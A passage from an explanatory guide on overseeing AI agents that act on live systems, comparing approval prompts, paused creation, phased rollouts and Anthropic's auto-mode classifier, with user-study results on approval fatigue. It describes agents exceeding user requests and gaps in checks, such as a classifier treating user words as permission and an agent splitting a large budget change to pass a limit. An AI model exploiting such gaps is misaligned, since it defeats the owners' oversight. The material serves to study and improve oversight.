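1. The agent creates a copy of the policy that applies only to the first group and is switched on. The original stays in report-only mode for everyone.
2. The agent monitors sign-ins and recommends moving on, waiting or going back.
3. The administrator presses "Move to next phase", which adds the next groups to the copy. They can also return to the previous phase, or skip the remaining ones by marking the rollout complete.

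In December 2025, Microsoft also let the agent move through the phases by itself, on a schedule, once an administrator had accepted the plan. By June 2026, the documentation described only an administrator moving from one phase to the next, so a person has to act before the policy reaches more people.

If the policy blocks more than 10 percent of sign-ins in any phase, the rollout stops, the enabled copy returns to report-only mode, and the administrator receives a report on why sign-ins failed. Changing what the policy requires of users, such as a second proof of identity, cancels the rollout, so an administrator cannot test one requirement on the early groups and then impose a different one on the rest.

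Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and the first group contains 20. A policy that locked everyone out would affect 20 people instead of 1,000 before the rollout stopped. But a policy that locked out 5 percent of people in every group, and blocked about the same share of sign-ins, could pass all five phases and leave 50 people unable to work. The threshold also can't detect a policy that is too weak. If the agent mistakenly excluded the finance department, the policy wouldn't block anyone there, so the rollout would look successful.

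Starting with low-risk groups limits the harm but also makes the first results less informative. If everyone in the first group already signs in with a code from a phone, their sign-ins show little about how the policy will affect warehouse staff who don't. Microsoft's agent also takes into account how active each group is, because a group that rarely signs in may not provide enough data to judge the policy.

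The shop's owner could phase in spending in a similar way by giving the campaign a $100 cap at launch, if that is above the minimum Meta sets for the account. The campaign would reach the cap in about two days with the correct budget but in about 29 minutes with the mistaken one, and the owner would learn about the error after spending $100.

### What pausing again can undo

If a faulty campaign has spent $15,000 before somebody pauses it, the platform is unlikely to refund the money. Google credits advertisers for charges above Google's spending limits, but $15,000 is well below the $152,000 a month that a $5,000 daily budget allows. Correcting the budget doesn't recover the money either, because Google applies the new budget to the remaining days of the month without subtracting what the campaign has already overspent.

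The owner should pause the campaign before correcting its budget, because a correction may not take effect immediately. On Microsoft's advertising platform, budget changes generally apply after an hour or so, according to *Discover your budget options*. At $5,000 a day, the campaign would spend about $208 in that hour. For ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI bases each day's maximum on the highest budget active at any point that day. If the owner corrected the budget at 10 a.m. and left the campaign running, the maximum for that day would still be $10,000.

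A pause can also end without anyone deciding that the campaign is ready. Wix lets a program pause a campaign and schedule a date for it to resume. If an agent paused the faulty campaign for the weekend, the campaign could restart on Monday with the same budget. Anyone who pauses a campaign because of an error should cancel any scheduled resume date.

Some consequences extend beyond the advertising account. Customers who saw a wrong price may still expect the shop to honour it. Returning an access policy to report-only mode lets employees sign in again, but they have still lost a morning's work and may have missed a deadline.

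When an administrator removes Microsoft's policy-writing agent, its suggestions and activity records disappear, but according to Microsoft, every policy it created or changed stays in place. An administrator who removed the agent in response to a lockout would still have to switch off the policy that caused it, and would have lost the agent's records of why it suggested that policy.

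## Approval prompts compared with switched-off creation

Approval prompts and a paused start call on a person at different times and cover different actions.

| | Approval prompts | Paused start |
|---|---|---|
| When the person decides | Before each action, while the agent waits | After the agent has finished, whenever suits them |
| What they see | One tool call and its values | All the objects together, as the platform stores them |
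| Decisions for the shop's campaign | 17 | One review |
| If nobody responds | The work stops | The work finishes and stays off |
| Actions covered | Any tool call, including edits, deletions and messages | Only the creation of objects that can start switched off |

The strongest argument for prompts, shown in the last row, is that they let the owner stop the edits, deletions and messages that a paused start doesn't cover.

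### Seventeen prompts or one review

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. The shop's owner would have the same trouble. If the owner makes the request at 5 p.m. on Friday and goes home, the agent stops at the first prompt, for approval to create the campaign. It can't build anything else without the campaign, so on Monday the owner finds the prompt unanswered and has no campaign to review.

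An approval prompt can pause only part of an agent's work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that works out which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carries on with the rest. This would help an agent with several unrelated jobs. In the shop's case, the agent could write the text of the ads over the weekend, but it still couldn't build anything on Meta.

Approval prompts sometimes don't reach the user. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes a person who ran the OpenClaw agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval windows never appeared. The user kept a browser window open and authorised each step by hand.

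Answering one prompt at a time also hides errors in how the objects fit together, such as giving each of the four ad sets the full $50 a day instead of dividing it among them. If the owner spots a problem at the ninth prompt and refuses, the first eight objects still exist. If they were created live, some ads may already be running.

Creating objects in a paused state can just postpone the prompts. If the client asks for confirmation of every activation, as Meta expects clients to do, launching the campaign still triggers all 17. An owner who requires approval for both creation and activation gets 34 prompts, or 46 if each ad has its own creative.

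The simplest remedy is for the owner to review the objects and switch them on by hand. On X, the client could require approval for activate_campaign but not for activate_line_item, so a new campaign would need only one prompt. This is unsafe for a campaign that is already running, because the agent could add a line item and start it without asking. Meta has one activation tool for all three levels, so a per-tool approval setting can't apply to campaigns alone.

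### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent, without explaining the difference.

Neither figure proves that people were careless. If 99 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them.

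According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review of actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

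Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure more than trust in the agent, which matters if a tool learns from past approvals and offers to stop prompting.

### Anthropic's planted commands

In the same August announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

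The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most prompts, blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That decline is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would not fix whatever caused those early approvals. Building and launching the shop's campaign would also take 46 prompts, which would bring the owner close to the 50-prompt mark.

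Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the experiment's design favored that conclusion. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The commands were also the kind that auto mode is designed to block. A shop owner asked to approve spending their own money has more reason to check the request and needs less technical knowledge to understand it.

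Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

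### What people catch in other experiments

Independent researchers have found that people catch more than Anthropic's testers did, at least when the requests are easier to understand.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and each prompt plainly described the data, recipient or amount involved.

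In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half of the decisions were about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

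Four groups saw different information. The first saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw the exact values in the tool call. The third saw all of that plus the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, rearranged around a statement of what the action would do, such as sending a file built from raw invoice rows.

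| Experiment | What people saw | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding command | One per session | 14% |
| Yan | An everyday action in plain language | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The description and exact values | 6 of 12 | 57% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The values, instructions and full history | 6 of 12 | 68% |
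| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, arranged by consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People probably check more carefully when bad requests are common, and between a third and a half of the requests in the two independent experiments were bad. The wording and the tasks also differed, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed. The shop's case falls somewhere in between, because its requests concern familiar things such as budgets and pictures, but most of them are correct.

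Some people in Yan's experiment may have approved an action they hadn't requested because they liked the idea. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people in the group asked to approve every action agreed. No owner would want a budget 100 times too high, so approving one would be an oversight.

The results from Hossain and colleagues support showing people more than the next step. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging the facts by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the range included no effect. With the extra information, people also took longer to decide and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full history, and 33 with the facts arranged by consequence.

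The groups that saw the history were still answering prompts, so a prompt can supply some of the context that makes a finished campaign easier to judge. For example, before activation, the client could show the owner "You asked for $50 a day; this campaign's budget is $5,000."

### Do people review wholes better than steps?

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. One possible explanation is that people judge a whole piece of work better than its parts, which would favour a paused start.

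The rate at which users reject an agent's plans doesn't show how well they catch mistakes. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. Anthropic didn't report how many of the approved plans were faulty, so it's unknown how many mistakes users missed. The agent can also make errors during the work that weren't in the plan. At most, Anthropic's figures suggest that people engage with plans more than with individual commands.

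Research on reviewing finished work is less encouraging. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. With reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent over the same span, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people did not rise.

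The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would make more approvals reasonable, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. But the drop in comments is consistent with reviewers looking less closely. If the shop's agent produces ten good campaigns in a row, the owner may well skim the eleventh.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

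For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

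Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) took similar shortcuts. They treated a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had done the work properly, and they checked only parts of the output. The owner who reads the agent's tidy summary and opens two of the twelve ads does the same.

A paused start also lacks the useful interruption that a prompt provides. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong. The warnings that worked best interrupted people and were easy to verify. A paused campaign doesn't interrupt its owner, who has to decide to look at it and know what to look for.

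None of these experiments compared approving every action with reviewing a switched-off result. The closest, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), had 48 people supervise a simulated agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person checked some tasks only at the end and others at a few points along the way. Checking along the way cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

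Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29 percent when the agent made an error early, because it had less work to redo, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoints with a model that balances the time spent checking against the expected time spent finding an error and repeating the steps after it. The model places more checks when the agent is unreliable or its steps are slow.

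Zhou and colleagues measured time, not harm, so their result doesn't show which design would stop more bad campaigns. It does suggest a way to improve a paused start. If the agent has misunderstood which coats are on sale, all twelve ads will be wrong. The owner could ask it to build one ad, check it, and then have it build the other eleven, with all of them still paused.

### Which errors favour each design

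For a given kind of error, the expected loss under either design is:

expected loss = *p* × *L* × *m*

As before, *p* is the probability of the error and *L* the loss it causes, while *m* is the chance that the person misses it. The table shows the calculation for three of the shop's errors, using guessed probabilities chosen for illustration.

| Error | *p* | *L* | *m* with prompts | *m* with a paused start | Expected loss with prompts | Expected loss with a paused start |
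|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New campaign gets $5,000 a day | 3% | $13,200 | 80% | 50% | $317 | $198 |
| Each of four ad sets gets the full $50 for a week | 5% | $1,050 | 90% | 40% | $47 | $21 |
| Running campaign goes to $6,000 a day | 3% | $15,840 | 50% | 100% | $238 | $475 |

In the first row, the prompt might show the raw value 500000, which is harder to recognise as wrong than $5,000 on the platform's own page. The prompt is also one of 17. If the client converted the figure and the owner missed the error only 20 percent of the time, the expected loss with prompts would fall to $79, and prompts would be better.

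In the third row, a paused start can't help because the campaign is already live, so *m* is 100 percent. Any prompt the owner sometimes reads is an improvement. The owner is also more likely to read a single prompt about a budget than one of 17.

The first row uses the same *L* for both designs, which makes the paused start look worse than it is. If the owner approves a live campaign on Friday and misses the error, it runs unwatched for 64 hours. With a paused start, if the owner misses the error in Monday's review, the spending begins while the shop is open. If they then notice after eight hours, the overspend is $1,650, an eighth of the weekend's figure. Even if the owner missed the error in every Monday review, a paused start would cost less on average as long as they missed it more than an eighth of the time with prompts. Holding the prompts until Monday would give the same benefit, but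 the agent would have to wait too.

The comparison should also include the time each approach takes from the person. People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 16 seconds with a short description, and at that rate 17 prompts take less than five minutes. At 39 seconds each, they take about 11 minutes. A proper review of the finished campaign could easily take as long, so the main benefit of a paused start is that the person doesn't need to be available while the agent works.

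### Automated checking

An automated check is a third option. Software examines each action before it runs, lets most of them through and blocks the rest. Auto mode is one example, and Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Reading files and a few other safe actions go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's project.
2. A model called a classifier quickly judges everything else, including calls to connectors. It is set to be suspicious.
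3. If the quick check objects, the classifier reasons about the action more carefully before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way.

Claude Code prompts the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where nobody can answer, it ends the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It might make the same mistake if an agent misread a request to prepare a campaign as a request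 to launch it.

The classifier would have enough information to catch the shop's wrong budget, since its input would include both the owner's "50 dollars a day" and the value in the tool call. But Anthropic designed it to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and has published no results for wrong amounts. A fixed limit on budgets protects more reliably against that error.

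Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who rely on the client to ask before activating anything on Meta may no longer see a prompt, because the classifier may now make that decision. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

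Software can also decide which actions need a person's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs a model to require human approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and whenever it is in doubt. Safin and Balta call this kind of conditional pause escalation and distinguish it from a checkpoint, which stops the work at the same step every time. Escalation suits work in which only some cases are difficult, but it depends on something recognising the difficulty, and the shop's agent detected no problem with its budget. Activation is a good place for a checkpoint because the owner knows in advance that it matters.

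Referring an action to a person helps only if the person decides well. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People still approved those seven 46 percent of the time, slightly more often than people in the group that saw every action.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking too often can make a system less safe. An attacker could flood the reviewer with requests. Limited attention is a strong reason to combine a paused start with prompts. If creating a paused ad has no other effects, a prompt for it uses up attention that the owner will need for an activation or a deletion.

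### Supermetrics' four settings

Supermetrics, whose connector lets AI tools manage campaigns on seven advertising platforms, offers such a combination. It creates every new campaign paused, and the account owner then chooses when the AI needs a person's approval. Supermetrics' *How to manage ad campaigns with AI tools* describes four settings:

| Setting | Switching a campaign on | Changing a live campaign's budget | Other changes to a live campaign |
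|---|---|---|---|
| No human approval | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Going live | Approval | No approval | No approval |
| Budget + going live | Approval | Approval | No approval |
| All live changes | Approval | Approval | Approval |

In all four settings, the agent can build a paused campaign without asking for approval. With "Going live", the owner reviews the result and approves the launch, apparently as one decision for the whole campaign. But the agent could still raise a running campaign's budget from $60 to $6,000 a day. "Budget + going live" requires approval for that change too, and would probably suit the shop, where budgets seldom change. Only "All live changes" also requires approval before the agent can put last year's prices into a running ad. For an agency that edits hundreds of ads a day, this strictest setting might bring back approval fatigue.

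The "No human approval" setting weakens the protection of starting campaigns paused, because it lets the AI both create and enable them without asking anyone. Supermetrics rejects budget changes that are too large, but it advises users to split them into smaller steps, and an agent could do the same.

Choosing to be asked every time is less cautious than it seems. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67 percent of them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of such actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan can't say why, and the prompts the third group saw depended on the rules they chose. But "never" would have blocked every attempt to read private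 data without interfering with the task, and only ten of the 35 people chose it.

If the shop's owner never wants the agent to delete a campaign, blocking deletion is better than asking for approval. None of Supermetrics' four settings does this. The agent can remove a campaign on request, and Supermetrics can't recover it. Even "All live changes" is described as covering only live campaigns, so an agent might be able to remove without approval a paused one, including the campaign waiting for Monday's review.
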